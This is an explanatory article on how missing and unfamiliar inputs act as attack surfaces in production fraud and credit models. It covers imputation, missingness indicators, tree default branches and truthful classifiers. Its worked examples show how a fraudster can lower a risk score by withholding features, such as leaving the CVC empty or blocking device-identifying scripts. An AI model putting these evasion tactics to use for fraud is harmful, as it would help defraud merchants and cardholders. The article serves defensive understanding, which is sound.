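# Missing Features and Out-of-Distribution Inputs as Attack Surfaces in Production Machine Learning

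## Background: how a production model gets its inputs, and what can go wrong with them

A machine learning model is a program whose internal numbers have been adjusted by a training algorithm until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. The model is in production once an organisation runs it on live cases, for instance to block a payment, price a loan or flag an intruder on a network. For each case, it takes a list of input values called features, such as the age of an account or the number of failed payments, and returns an output, often a score. In a live case, a feature may have no value, or the whole case may be unlike anything in the training data. The software still has to respond somehow, and people can learn to trigger that response deliberately. Missing and unfamiliar inputs are therefore an attack surface, the security term for the points where someone can act on a system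 from outside.

The harm a missing or strange value can do depends on who controls it and what the system does with it. An empty email field looks the same in a database whether a broken web form or a thief left it empty. The broken form makes the merchant's model somewhat less accurate, but the thief has chosen one of the model's inputs, and gains some influence over the decision if empty fields tend to lead to approval.

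### One card payment, from checkout to decision

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen components of a typical production system, using platforms at Uber and Google as references. A single payment passes through only a few of them. The payments company Stripe documents its fraud system, Radar, in enough detail to trace a payment through it.

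The buyer supplies some of the raw data by typing a card number and perhaps a name, an email address and a billing address. A script on the checkout page collects the IP address and details of the browser, screen and device. Much of this reaches Radar only if the merchant's website sends it. In *Risk factors recommendations*, Stripe estimates what each item adds to its fraud model: 36% for device characteristics and activity, 12% for the IP address, 11% for the email, 3% for the name and 1% for the billing address. These are the vendor's own figures, but their order matters because the most useful data come from a script that runs on the buyer's machine.

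Missing inputs are common at this stage. Stripe's *Rules reference* mentions checkout pages that never ask for an email, and bugs that drop a field. The buyer's bank can also compare the address and the CVC (the short security code printed on the card) with its own records. This check has five possible results: "pass", "fail", and three that mean there is no answer, which are "unavailable" (the bank will not check), "unchecked" (it has not checked yet) and "not provided" (nobody supplied the data).

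Next, software turns raw events into features, such as the number of charges a business has processed in the past seven days. Stripe's *Shepherd*, an account of its feature platform, describes batch jobs that work through historical data and streaming jobs that update values as events arrive. Computing more in advance makes lookups faster but values older. Stripe got 99% of its streaming updates through within 150 milliseconds, but some of the customer counts available to Radar's rules can lag by up to 72 hours, so a value can be present but out of date. When Stripe built its first model on Shepherd, for fraud in euro bank payments, it had to reproduce the delay of batch data in the training set. Otherwise the model would have learned from fresher values than it would get in use, a mismatch that engineers call training-serving skew.

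Computing features can also make different situations look the same. One Radar feature is the number of seconds since a merchant first saw an email address. It is missing both when the buyer gave no email and when the buyer gave one the merchant has never seen. Some card features cover only payments from 2020 onwards, so a loyal customer who last paid in 2019 looks like a new one.

The finished values go into a feature store, a database built for fast lookup while the payment is pending. Feast's *Getting online features*, which documents an older version of an open-source store, lists five status codes: the value is present, the store has no such value, the record exists but is empty, the value is too old, or the system has failed. Code that replaces the last four with the same blank value loses the distinction between a new customer and a crashed server.

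The model then receives a row of features, some of them blank. The software may fill a blank with an estimate (imputation), add a yes-or-no feature recording that the value was absent (a missingness indicator), or use a sentinel value, an ordinary-looking number that stands for "no value". Sentinels often enter the data without anyone choosing to use them. For example, a rule language for fraud checks that Microsoft documented as of July 2025 returned 0.0 for a numeric attribute missing from the payment data and an empty string for missing text. Later steps could not distinguish an account with no recorded balance from one with a balance of zero.

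Radar outputs a risk score from 0 to 100. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, a score of 65 or more is classed by default as elevated risk, and a score of 75 or more as highest risk. The risk level can also be "not assessed", so the model's result can be missing too.

Rules that act on the score and on individual features run last. Radar first runs rules that request 3D Secure, an extra step in which the buyer authenticates the payment, and then rules that allow, block or send to review. A payment that matches an allow rule skips the block and review rules. Any comparison that involves a missing value is false, even with NOT in front of it. A payment with no email therefore gets past a rule that blocks every payment whose email domain differs from one trusted domain. The same convention makes an allow rule stricter, because a payment without the required value doesn't match and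 goes on to the remaining checks.

The convention for handling missing values is not obvious, and Stripe's *Changes to custom Radar rule evaluation* announced a revision to it for the end of May 2024. Until then, the rule "block if the domain is not X" let through a payment with no email, while "block if NOT (the domain is X)" blocked it. Few merchants are likely to have noticed the difference. They can explicitly check for a missing value, but they have to think of doing it.

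Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* describes a built-in rule that blocks payments that fail the bank's CVC check. The current version exempts payments that Radar rates low-risk. The rule does not block payments that come without a CVC, because digital wallets such as Apple Pay usually do not supply one. A thief who has a card number but no CVC can therefore avoid this rule by leaving the field empty, if the merchant's form allows it, whereas a wrong guess could trigger it. Radar's risk score or the bank may still stop the payment.

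### Three kinds of missingness

Whether a missing value carries information depends on why it is missing. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three kinds, according to what the probability of a value being missing depends on. R denotes the pattern of missing values.

Data are missing completely at random when P(R | observed values, hidden values) = P(R), where R records which values are missing. For example, if a network timeout drops the IP lookup for one payment in a thousand, regardless of who is paying, the payments that kept their IP address are a fair sample of all payments.

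Data are missing at random when the pattern of missing values, R, depends only on observed values, so that P(R | observed values, hidden values) = P(R | observed values). For example, suppose a merchant's website asks for an email address, its phone app does not, and every record shows which of them the buyer used. The missing addresses meet the definition because, once the analyst knows the channel, whether an address is missing does not depend on the address itself. The gaps are still entirely systematic. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) reports that several statisticians have called the name a misnomer for this reason.

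Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed values. For example, buyers whose billing postcode does not match their bank's records leave the postcode blank more often than other buyers. Anyone who hides a value because of what it is creates this kind of missingness.

A merchant generally can't tell from its own data which kind of missing data it has. Suppose it receives 1,000 payments with an optional postcode field. Buyers fill in the field for 800 of them, and the bank confirms 760 postcodes and rejects 40. The other 200 are blank. Buyers might have skipped the field out of haste, in which case the blanks could resemble the rest, with 190 good postcodes and 10 bad ones. Or all 200 blanks might hide bad postcodes, meaning that every buyer with a good postcode entered it and 200 of the 240 buyers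 with a bad one did not. The merchant's database holds the same three numbers in both cases (760, 40 and 200), so a test that uses only those numbers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved the general result. They split the distribution of everything, seen and unseen, into three factors:

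f(observed, hidden, R) = f(R) × f(observed | R) × f(hidden | observed, R)

The data inform the first two factors. The third describes the hidden values within each pattern of gaps and comes only from the analyst's assumptions. The analyst can therefore take any fitted model in which data are missing not at random and replace its third factor with f(hidden | observed), computed from the same fitted model. This assumes that, once the observed values are known, the hidden values follow the same distribution whatever the pattern of gaps. The result is a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data exactly as well as the original and differs from it only in what it implies about the hidden values.

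Some comparisons and tests are still possible despite the theorem. An analyst who is confident that a particular family of models is right can compare its members, but the result is only as reliable as that assumption. Mohan and Pearl also use a stricter definition of missing at random, under which whether a value is missing may depend only on variables that every record contains. This definition has testable consequences, so data can sometimes refute it, although passing such a test does not prove that it holds.

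Outside information is better for detecting unrecorded values. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health data put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. The provider's records alone could not have shown that so many vaccinations were missing.

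### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the model was trained on. It might be the first payment through a new kind of wallet, an order for four hundred identical gift cards, or a combination of missing values that no training example contained. The term describes a single input, regardless of motive.

Drift is a change over time in the whole stream of cases a deployed model receives. The distribution of inputs can change, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes can. If x is the features and y is the outcome, here fraud or no fraud, these are changes in P(x) and P(y | x) respectively, the two factors in P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

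If only P(x) changes, the change is called covariate shift. For example, many buyers send expensive goods to new addresses in December. If these orders are no riskier than they were in June, the relation the model learned still holds, although the model may have seen few such orders in training. A change in P(y | x) is usually called concept drift. For example, fraudsters might start buying accounts that are several years old. The mix of account ages in the traffic would hardly change, but an old account would no longer indicate a safe buyer. Concept drift is harder to notice than covariate shift because the inputs look normal and the merchant learns of the fraud only when cardholders dispute their charges.

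Missing values blur this distinction. Zhou and colleagues studied changes in record-keeping alone, such as a hospital adding a question about vaccination to its intake form, which change the data even though the patients stay the same. If the records include missingness indicators and the gaps do not depend on hidden values, this is a covariate shift and the best predictor stays the same. If the system instead stores missing values as 0, a recorded 0 can be either a true zero or a gap, and the mix of the two changes with the record-keeping. The relation between recorded inputs and outcomes then changes too.

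The damage can be large. In one of their examples, two features carry identical information. The first is almost always missing during training and the second almost always present, but in use this is reversed. The best linear model for the training data puts practically all its weight on the second feature, so in use it does no better than always guessing the average outcome. In another example, the model does worse than that, and the gap can be made arbitrarily large. These examples were constructed to be extreme, but they show how much can depend on whether a feature arrives, which several kinds of people can influence.

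### Who causes the missing or strange value

Inputs often go wrong by accident. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* recounts an outage at Google in which a data-fetching call began to fail for part of the data and returned the error code -1. The feature was a whole number for which -1 was a legal value, so everything looked normal. The model trained daily on the previous day's traffic, so the error codes became training data. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 also began with an internal fault, in a file of features. Such faults show how a system behaves when a value is wrong, and an attacker who notices can try to cause the same behavior.

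The person being judged wants a favourable decision and can choose what to type, which device and account to use, and whether to let a script run, but only in their own case. Evasion means changing an input while the model is in use so that it decides wrongly, as when a buyer disguises the device behind a stolen card. Withholding means deliberately leaving out a true value to get a better decision, without stating anything false, as when the buyer with the mismatched postcode skips the optional field. Blanks are hard to penalise because many honest people also skip optional fields, for privacy or out of impatience. Some people create many blanks at once by opening a new account, whose history features are correctly empty because it has no history. Stripe reported in May 2026 that fraudsters spread stolen-card activity over several accounts to escape detection for longer.

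A supplier of training data has no direct influence on the case being decided but can strongly influence what the model learns. Poisoning means changing that data so that the model learns something the attacker wants, and it does not require false data. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) considers a supplier who can only hide true entries, and points out that this attack remains possible even when contributors cryptographically sign every value. The person being judged may also be a supplier, since many systems, like the one at Google, retrain on the cases they have just decided.

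An outsider may be able to disrupt a data source without access to either the payment or the training set, by overloading or breaking a service that the features depend on, such as one that looks up IP addresses. The outsider then controls whether a value arrives, for thousands of cases at once, but usually not what the software puts in its place. The aim may be simply to cause disruption, or to get particular payments through while a check lacks its data. Which of these is possible depends on how the operator has set the system to handle payments that have no score. Allowing them (fail-open) can let fraudulent payments through, while blocking them (fail-closed) lets a saboteur halt the merchant's sales.

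## How models fill in missing values, and how hiding a value changes the score

When a feature is missing, most software fills in a value and computes a score anyway. The value it fills in determines whether a person can gain by hiding the true one. The effect is easiest to calculate in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a merchant scores payments on two features. "New device" is 1 if the merchant has never seen the buyer's device and 0 if it has. "Failed payments" is the number of the buyer's recent payments that failed. The model is:

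log-odds of fraud = −3 + 2.5 × new device + 0.8 × failed payments

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud, so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The software fills in missing values with the averages across all payments, which are 0.1 for new device and 0.4 for failed payments.

A fraudster with a new device and five failed payments has log-odds of −3 + 2.5 + 4 = 3.5, which is a fraud probability of 0.97. If the number of failed payments is missing, the software uses 0.4 instead of 5. The log-odds fall to −0.18 and the probability to 0.46, so a merchant that blocks everything above 0.5 would let the payment through. If both features are missing, the log-odds are −3 + 0.25 + 0.32 = −2.43 and the probability is 0.08. The fraudster might hide both features by blocking the script that identifies devices and opening a new account with no payment history.

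The general rule follows from the fact that a linear model adds up separate terms. If feature j has weight w_j and true value x_j, and the software fills its gaps with c_j, then hiding it changes the log-odds by:

w_j × (c_j − x_j)

Hiding the failed payments changes the score by 0.8 × (0.4 − 5) = −3.68, and hiding the device changes it by 2.5 × (0.1 − 1) = −2.25. Someone who wants a low score gains by hiding a feature whenever this product is negative. For a feature that raises the score, this happens when the true value is higher than the filled one. The changes add up, so the best plan is to hide every feature with a negative product and reveal the rest. The fraudster can do this without knowing the weights, as long as they know which features count against a buyer and whether their own values are worse than average.

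Buyers whose values are good get slightly worse scores when those values are missing. A buyer with a familiar device and no failed payments scores 0.05 with both values present and 0.08 with both missing. An honest buyer whose browser blocks the script will probably never notice the difference.

### Defaults, averages and estimates

The simplest way to fill in a missing value is with a fixed default, often 0. In fraud detection this tends to favor the buyer, because many features count bad events and 0 is the best possible value. Median imputation uses the middle value of the training data instead. In this example, only one device in ten is new, so the median for the new-device feature is 0. If more than half of all buyers have no failed payments, the median for that feature is also 0, and median imputation gives the same result as a default of 0.

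Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the features that are present. Suppose buyers on new devices averaged 2.2 failed payments in the training data and buyers on familiar devices averaged 0.2, giving the overall average of 0.4. If the fraudster hides only the failed payments, the software fills in 2.2 because the device is new. If the fraudster hides both values, the software has nothing to predict from, so it fills in the averages.

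| What fills the gap | Fraudster hides failed payments | Fraudster hides both features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed default or median) | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Regression estimate | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Regression imputation therefore gives some protection as long as a revealing feature remains visible. It also makes an attacker's best plan harder to work out, because hiding one feature changes the estimates for other hidden features. But the estimate describes a typical buyer with the same visible features, and a fraudster with five failures on a new device is still riskier than that typical buyer.

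Amazon Fraud Detector, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used several of these treatments. According to AWS's *GetEventPrediction*, models trained in the service replace missing numbers with means or medians, and missing categories with special values. For models that a customer imports from SageMaker, Amazon's general machine learning platform, an explicit null stays "null", while a variable left out of the request gets its default value. A request can leave out all but one variable.

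The customer must set a default for every variable. AWS's *Variables* lists what the console enters if the customer doesn't change it: 0 for whole numbers, 0.0 for decimals, false for yes-or-no values and an empty string for text. Whether "false" is a safe default depends on how the customer has phrased the variable. A missing answer to "are the login credentials valid?" becomes a no, which should raise suspicion, but a missing answer to "has this card been reported stolen?" also becomes a no, which should not. According to the same page, both rules and models use the default when no value arrives, which seems to conflict with the means and medians described on the other page. If both pages are accurate, a rule may receive 0 for failed payments while the model receives an average.

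One bad value can also remove several features. Fraud Detector calculates the distances between the buyer's IP address, billing postcode and shipping postcode. In AWS's example, an invalid shipping postcode prevents the service from calculating two of the three distances, so it uses placeholder values for them. AWS closed Fraud Detector to new customers on November 7, 2025.

Treatments can also differ within one product. *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*, a page on H2O's Driverless AI software, describes linear models that replace a missing value with the mean and TensorFlow neural networks that, by default, replace it with a number five standard deviations below the mean. This number marks the blank as unusual, and a network that saw many blanks in training can learn what they imply. If a feature was always present in training, the network had no chance to learn this, and it could treat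 a blank as an extraordinarily low number of failed payments.

Developers still have good reasons to use simple fills. Josse (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, showed that filling with a constant such as the mean is consistent for prediction when missingness is uninformative, meaning that with unlimited data, the learning method approaches the best predictions possible from the incomplete records. Mean imputation distorts the distribution of the data, which is why statisticians usually warn against it, but the distortion matters less to someone who only wants accurate predictions.

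*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that such results depend on the model being able to distinguish filled-in values from real ones. The average of 0.4 failed payments meets this condition because a real count is never 0.4, so a flexible model can learn to treat 0.4 as a code for "missing". The median of 0 fails it because filled-in zeros are identical to real ones. A linear model can't treat 0.4 as a code, since it only multiplies the value by a weight. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) shows that filling with a constant does not in general give a linear model the best possible predictions, even for normally distributed data.

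All of these guarantees apply only when values go missing in the same way in production as in training, which is no longer true once a fraudster starts hiding values.

### Missingness indicators, and why their weights go stale

A missingness indicator gives a linear model the clue it lacks. If the indicator for feature j has weight v_j, hiding the feature now changes the log-odds by:

w_j × (c_j − x_j) + v_j

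If both weights are positive, hiding a value lowers the score only when the true value is above c_j + v_j / w_j, so the indicator moves the break-even point but doesn't remove it. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* shows that training a linear model on zero-filled data with indicators is a way to find the best constants to fill in. With zeros in the gaps, a blank contributes v_j and a real value contributes w_j × x_j, so a blank has the same effect as a real value of v_j / w_j. The model still fills each gap with a constant, but it learns that constant from the training data.

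The values missing from the training data went missing before anyone had a reason to hide them. Suppose database timeouts erased the failed-payment count from 1,000 training payments, 100 of which were fraudulent. The example model already predicts about this 10% rate when it fills in the average, so the missing-value indicator gets a weight near 0. Fraudsters then discover that they can hide the count, and they make 400 more fraudulent payments this way. The odds of fraud among payments with a missing count rise fivefold, from 100:900 to 500:900. If the new frauds otherwise resemble the old ones, the indicator's weight should now be about 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5, but the production model still uses a weight near 0.

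Retraining would correct the weight once enough cardholders had disputed their charges, but it would also raise the scores of buyers whose data went missing by accident. With the new weight, the fraudster on a new device who hides five failed payments scores 0.81 instead of 0.46, and a buyer on a familiar device whose data were lost in a timeout scores 0.26 instead of 0.06. Hiding would still lower the score of anyone with three or more failed payments, because the break-even point is only 0.4 + 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.4. To deter everyone, the merchant would have to treat a blank as at least as bad as the worst true value anyone might hide. Some researchers have designed classifiers that remove the incentive to hide values less crudely.

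Values missing for innocent reasons can also give the indicator a negative weight. If the missing values in the training data came mostly from trusted corporate customers whose software never sends the number, the weight might be −1. Hiding the number would then lower every buyer's score, even for a buyer with no failed payments.

The relationship a model learns between missing values and the label can stop holding even without an attacker. In *classification model that can handle missing values w/o learning from missing values*, a message to the mailing list of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user described training data in which one group of features was missing from 90% of the rows. Positive cases were much more common in the rows that had those features. The test data always had them, and the model predicted far too many positives. The user had not added missing-value indicators,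 but the model was made of decision trees, which can learn the pattern of missing values without them.

### The default branch in decision trees

XGBoost, a widely used open-source library, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sends a case left or right at a series of splits, such as "fewer than two failed payments?", until the case reaches a final branch with a number attached. Every split has a default direction, which a case follows when the value the split needs is missing (Chen and Guestrin, 2016).

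XGBoost learns the direction by trying both. For every training case it calculates g and h, the first and second derivatives of the prediction error with respect to the current prediction. G and H are the sums of g and h over the cases in a branch. The gain from a split is:

½ × [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

L and R mark the left and right branches, and λ and γ are penalties that discourage complicated trees. The algorithm calculates the gain of each possible split twice, first sending all cases with missing values to the right and then sending them all to the left. It keeps the combination of split and direction with the highest gain.

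For example, suppose a split sends 50 honest payments with few failures to the left and 20 fraudulent payments with many failures to the right. Another 10 payments have no recorded number, and 8 of them are honest. If the model starts from a prediction of 0.5, g is 0.5 for an honest payment and −0.5 for a fraudulent one, and h is always 0.25. Without penalties, the first two terms in the brackets add up to 72.3 if the 10 payments go left and 56.5 if they go right, so the model sends missing values left. Each branch outputs −G / H, which is −1.87 on the left and 2 on the right, or fraud probabilities of 0.13 and 0.88. A fraudster who hides five failed payments moves from the right branch to the left.

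That direction at least comes from evidence about 10 payments, but when a feature was never missing in training, there is no evidence. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the library learns the directions during training, but gives no rule for this case. Chen and Guestrin's algorithm implies a tie, because with no missing cases to move, both passes produce the same groups and the same gain. The stored direction then depends on how the program breaks ties. In a forum thread titled *Get_split_value_histogram Method Doesn't Return Actual Splits*, a user printed part of a model trained on the Titanic's passenger list, where the ticket class is always recorded. The printed splits on ticket class send missing values the same way as values below the threshold. If a fraud model did the same, hiding the number of failed payments would have the same effect as having very few. One printout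 doesn't establish how every version and setting behaves, but operators can print their own model to check.

Other libraries document their rule. If a feature was never missing in training, scikit-learn's histogram-based gradient boosting sends missing values to whichever branch received the most training samples. H2O's *Missing Values* describes the same rule. Most payments are legitimate, so in a fraud model the larger branch will often be the lower-risk one. CatBoost, another tree library, treats a missing number as smaller than all others by default, according to its *algorithm missing values processing*. Where low numbers indicate lower risk, hiding a value also helps the attacker, unless the training data contained enough missing values linked to fraud for the trees to separate them from the low numbers.

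Developers of scikit-learn have debated the majority rule for random forests, which are also collections of decision trees, in the thread *BUG(?) Missing-values in RandomForest only during inference time*. The developer who opened it gave the example of 1,000 training cases in one class and 10 in the other. If a feature has no gaps in training but is missing in use, the rule pushes the prediction towards the larger class. The proposed alternative was to choose the branch at random, in proportion to the number of training cases in each. This would remove the consistent bias, but a fraudster who can resubmit a payment could keep trying until the draw was favourable. Another participant suggested warning users when a feature is missing for the first time. Others disagreed, arguing that neither strategy is right or wrong in general. A warning would be useful to an operator worried about manipulation,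 because a gap that never occurred in training is worth investigating.

Storage formats can create a related problem. A sparse matrix saves memory by leaving out zeros, and XGBoost's trees treat the omitted entries as missing. If the merchant stores failed-payment counts this way, every buyer with no failures has a missing value in training, and the default direction reflects their good record. Someone who hides five failures is then treated like a buyer with none. Converting the data to an ordinary table restores the zeros, which the trees treat as real values, so the same customer can get a different score depending on the format. XGBoost's linear models treat missing values as zeros in both formats.

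### What happens when the rate of missing values changes

Researchers have studied how models perform when more, fewer or different values are missing in use than in training. They considered benign causes, such as a new hospital form or a different laboratory method. Their results are relevant to attacks mainly because they show how much a change in which values are missing can affect a model, even when nobody intends harm.

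Zhou and colleagues proved a reduction to covariate shift for data with missingness indicators, but it requires the gaps to be random or to depend only on features that every record contains. A fraudster who hides the number of failed payments because it is high breaks this condition, so the reduction doesn't cover withholding.

In the worse of the two examples without indicators, the outcome is y = b × x₁ + c × x₂ + noise, where x₂ = a × x₁ + noise and each noise term has a variance of 1. With a = −10, b = 10 and c = 1, the two contributions of x₁ cancel out, so y is the sum of the two noise terms and has a variance of 2. The best model trained on complete data predicts 10 × x₁ + x₂. If x₁ then always arrives as 0, the model predicts x₂ alone, and nothing cancels the x₁ term in it. The model's average squared error rises to 101, while always guessing the average of y would give an error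 of 2.

Zhou and colleagues also found a way to correct for random gaps using the share of nonzero values in each column. If 60% of patients have a vaccination on record in the training data but only 30% in the new data, and the patients are otherwise alike, the new data is missing half of the vaccinations that the old system would have recorded. Ratios like this are enough to recover the best predictor for the new data, without new outcomes and without knowing how many values were missing to begin with. The correction fails if people choose which values to hide, because the remaining values are no longer a fair sample.

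Another approach is to train the model to handle patterns of missing values it has not yet seen. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, randomly removed additional values from the training data and trained a neural network to predict the right outcome with and without them. Where the network was already confident about a case, they also trained it to give the same answer after more values were removed. Across several benchmark datasets, their method did consistently better than existing ones when the pattern of missing values changed between training and testing. It also did better when nothing was missing.

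Random blanking would probably make a fraud model less dependent on any one feature, but it could also teach the model to ignore deliberate gaps. Lee and colleagues make no assumption about why values are missing in use, but the gaps they add are unrelated to the hidden value and to the outcome. The model therefore sees many extra blanks that don't help it predict fraud. If the original data contained few suspicious blanks, the model will learn to score a payment whose number of failures is hidden like an average payment with the same visible features, which is what the fraudster in the example wants.

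Newer kinds of models, such as tabular foundation models, also have this problem. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. The user gives it labelled rows as examples, and it predicts the outcome for a new row without further training. The original version of TabPFN, the first such model, replaced missing values with zeros, which Lee and colleagues note can cause trouble when zero already has a meaning.

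*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) tests four of these models, along with XGBoost and a random forest, on six datasets of gut bacteria. The task was to distinguish patients with a disease, such as diabetes or cirrhosis, from people without it. A zero in such data can mean that a species is absent or that the laboratory failed to detect it. The researchers changed only the new rows, not the example rows. They altered species that seemed to matter little for the diagnosis, by removing common ones, replacing small amounts with zeros, or replacing zeros with plausible amounts. They distinguish this from an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for the change that causes the most error.

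Replacing zeros with nonzero values did the most damage. It lowered the AUROC of the model TabDPT by up to 32 percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost was the most stable, but its diagnosis still changed for 15 to 25% of people on two of the datasets. Adding zeros improved TabDPT by up to 20 points, but another foundation model, ConTextTab, changed about 85% of its predictions on one dataset at the highest setting. Removing common species usually did little harm, and on one dataset it improved both tree-based models.

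The datasets were small, and the one with the 85% figure had only about five people from the smaller class in each test group. The researchers also rescaled every row to add up to 1 after changing it, which altered the amounts of the important species too, so some of the damage may come from the rescaling. The results are still a warning that values with little apparent bearing on the outcome can change such a model's decision when they appear or disappear.

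## People who withhold data to get a better decision

Treating every blank as the worst possible value deters people from hiding data, but it also penalizes honest buyers whose data has gaps. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for a better compromise in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*. They asked which classifier (a model that outputs a decision, such as accept or reject) makes the fewest mistakes when applicants can leave out whatever they like.

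Their main example is admission to US colleges, most of which require a score from a standardised test, either the SAT or the ACT. Many applicants take both and then decide whether to report both scores or only the better one. The college can't distinguish an applicant who took one test from one who took both and hid a score. Law schools that accept either of two entrance exams create the same choice. So did universities that let students switch a course to pass/fail during the COVID-19 pandemic, often after the students knew how they had done. Loan applicants can omit information that the law doesn't require them to give, and a ship's crew can switch off its tracking transmitter.

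### Classifiers that never punish disclosure

In the researchers' model, each applicant has a true record x, which contains a star for any value the applicant really lacks. The applicant may replace more values with stars but can't change or invent one. The notation x → x′ means that someone with record x can send x′. Every applicant knows the classifier f, wants to be accepted (f = 1), and sends whichever version of the record achieves that, if any does. If y is the correct decision, the classifier's error rate is:

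Pr[y ≠ max f(x′) over all x′ with x → x′]

A classifier is truthful if revealing more never hurts, that is, if f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′. Any classifier has a truthful equivalent, which gives each applicant the best result they could have obtained by choosing what to hide. Applicants get the same decisions without hiding anything, so the search for the best classifier can be limited to truthful ones. A truthful classifier isn't necessarily a good one, since a classifier that accepts everybody is also truthful.

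In the simplest version of the admissions example, each score is high (h), low (l) or missing (\*), and the SAT comes first. The college would ideally accept (h, h), (h, l), (h, \*) and (\*, h), and reject (l, h). But an applicant with (l, h) can hide the SAT score and send (\*, h), so the college must either accept both groups or reject everyone who sends (\*, h). In the researchers' example, the best classifier accepts only (h, h), (h, l) and (h, \*), so it rejects people who took only the ACT and did well.

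Suppose a college has 200 applicants with high ACT scores. Half took only the ACT, and 60 of them deserve a place. The other half also have low SAT scores, and 20 of them deserve a place. If nobody hid anything, the college could accept the first group and reject the second, wrongly accepting 40 applicants and wrongly rejecting 20, for a total of 60 mistakes. Once applicants know this policy, the second group hides its SAT scores, and the college accepts all 200, making 40 + 80 = 120 mistakes. Rejecting everyone would be better, with 60 + 20 = 80 mistakes, although it would turn away 60 deserving applicants who hid nothing.

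This conflict exists only because some honest applicants have not taken both tests. If all honest applicants had, the college could reject every incomplete application, and applicants would have to reveal both scores. A payments company can rarely reject every incomplete payment, because so many legitimate payments have missing data.

### Three ways to build one

Krishnaswamy and colleagues' first method, MINCUT, finds the truthful classifier with the fewest errors when the decision-maker knows how common each record is and how often each deserves acceptance. It represents the problem as a network with a source, a sink and a point for every possible record. The link from the source to each record has a capacity equal to the share of applicants who have that record and should be rejected, and the link from the record to the sink has a capacity equal to the share who have it and should be accepted.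 Links with infinite capacity run from each record to every other record it can turn into.

A cut divides the points into a source side and a sink side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the links that cross from the first to the second. The classifier rejects the records on the source side and accepts those on the sink side. Each rejected record adds the number of its deserving applicants to the cut's capacity, and each accepted record adds the number of its undeserving ones, so the capacity is the classifier's total error. Accepting x′ while rejecting x is ruled out because it would cut a link of infinite capacity. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut efficiently. With the invented numbers, the cut has a capacity of 80 if both groups are rejected, 120 if both are accepted, and infinity if (\*, h) is accepted and (l, h) is rejected.

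In practice, the decision-maker has only a sample of past cases, and MINCUT generalizes little from one record to another. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, a new record will almost certainly match nothing in the sample, so MINCUT rejects it. Grouping values into a few bins reduces this problem.

The second method, HILL-CLIMBING, uses a theorem that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of smaller classifiers that accepts an applicant if any of its members does. Each member uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks any of them. For example, one might use only the SAT, another only the ACT and a third both. Revealing more features never hurts an applicant, because it can only add members that might accept them.

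The algorithm trains the collection by refitting each member in turn to the training cases that all the others reject, since these are the only cases whose outcome that member can change. It repeats this until the number of errors stops falling, which usually took five passes or fewer. k features can form up to 2^k sets, so the researchers used either a few selected features or only sets of one or two features.

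The third method, Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression, can use every feature. It is a linear model like the one in the fraud example, but it scales every feature so that no value is negative, stores missing values as 0, and resets any negative weight to 0 after each training step. Revealing a value therefore cannot lower an applicant's score.

A feature that counts against the applicant would get a weight of 0. The researchers therefore suggest adding a reversed copy of it, or splitting it into bins with separate weights. A merchant could replace the number of failed payments with "10 minus failed payments" and score buyers for safety instead of risk. A blank would then count the same as ten failures. If the merchant kept the weight of 0.8 from the earlier example, a buyer on a familiar device whose count was lost in a timeout would have a fraud probability of 0.99. Training on data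 with values missing for innocent reasons can reduce that weight, but the model then makes less use of the count for buyers whose count is known.

### What happened on credit data

The researchers tested the methods on four public sets of credit applications, from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced each set so that half the applicants belonged to each class and guessing would be right about half the time. The balanced sets had between 600 and 13,272 applicants. The researchers deleted values at random to imitate innocent gaps, and reported their main results for 20% missing. The comparison model was an ordinary logistic regression that fills gaps with the average or the most common category. For this model, a program worked out what each applicant should hide.

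The table gives the share of correct decisions when all features were available. The truthful methods have one column each because withholding doesn't change their results.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, everyone honest | Ordinary model, applicants withhold | Non-negative weights, binned features | Hill-climbing, four selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | .802 | .701 | .805 | .795 |
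| Germany | .663 | .523 | .653 | .625 |
| Poland | .729 | .507 | .773 | .678 |
| Taiwan | .657 | .501 | .667 | .648 |

When people withheld data, the ordinary model did about as well as a coin toss on the Polish and Taiwanese datasets. Nobody could gain by withholding data from MINCUT, but it did little better than a coin toss on all four datasets when it had to use every feature.

Binning explains some of the third method's advantage, because it helps ordinary logistic regression too. With binned features and honest applicants, the ordinary model scored .783 on Poland and the truthful model scored .773. Across the four datasets, the truthful model was 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one when everyone was honest, and 8 to 27 points more accurate when applicants withheld data. Without binning, the truthful model's accuracy on Poland was only .607.

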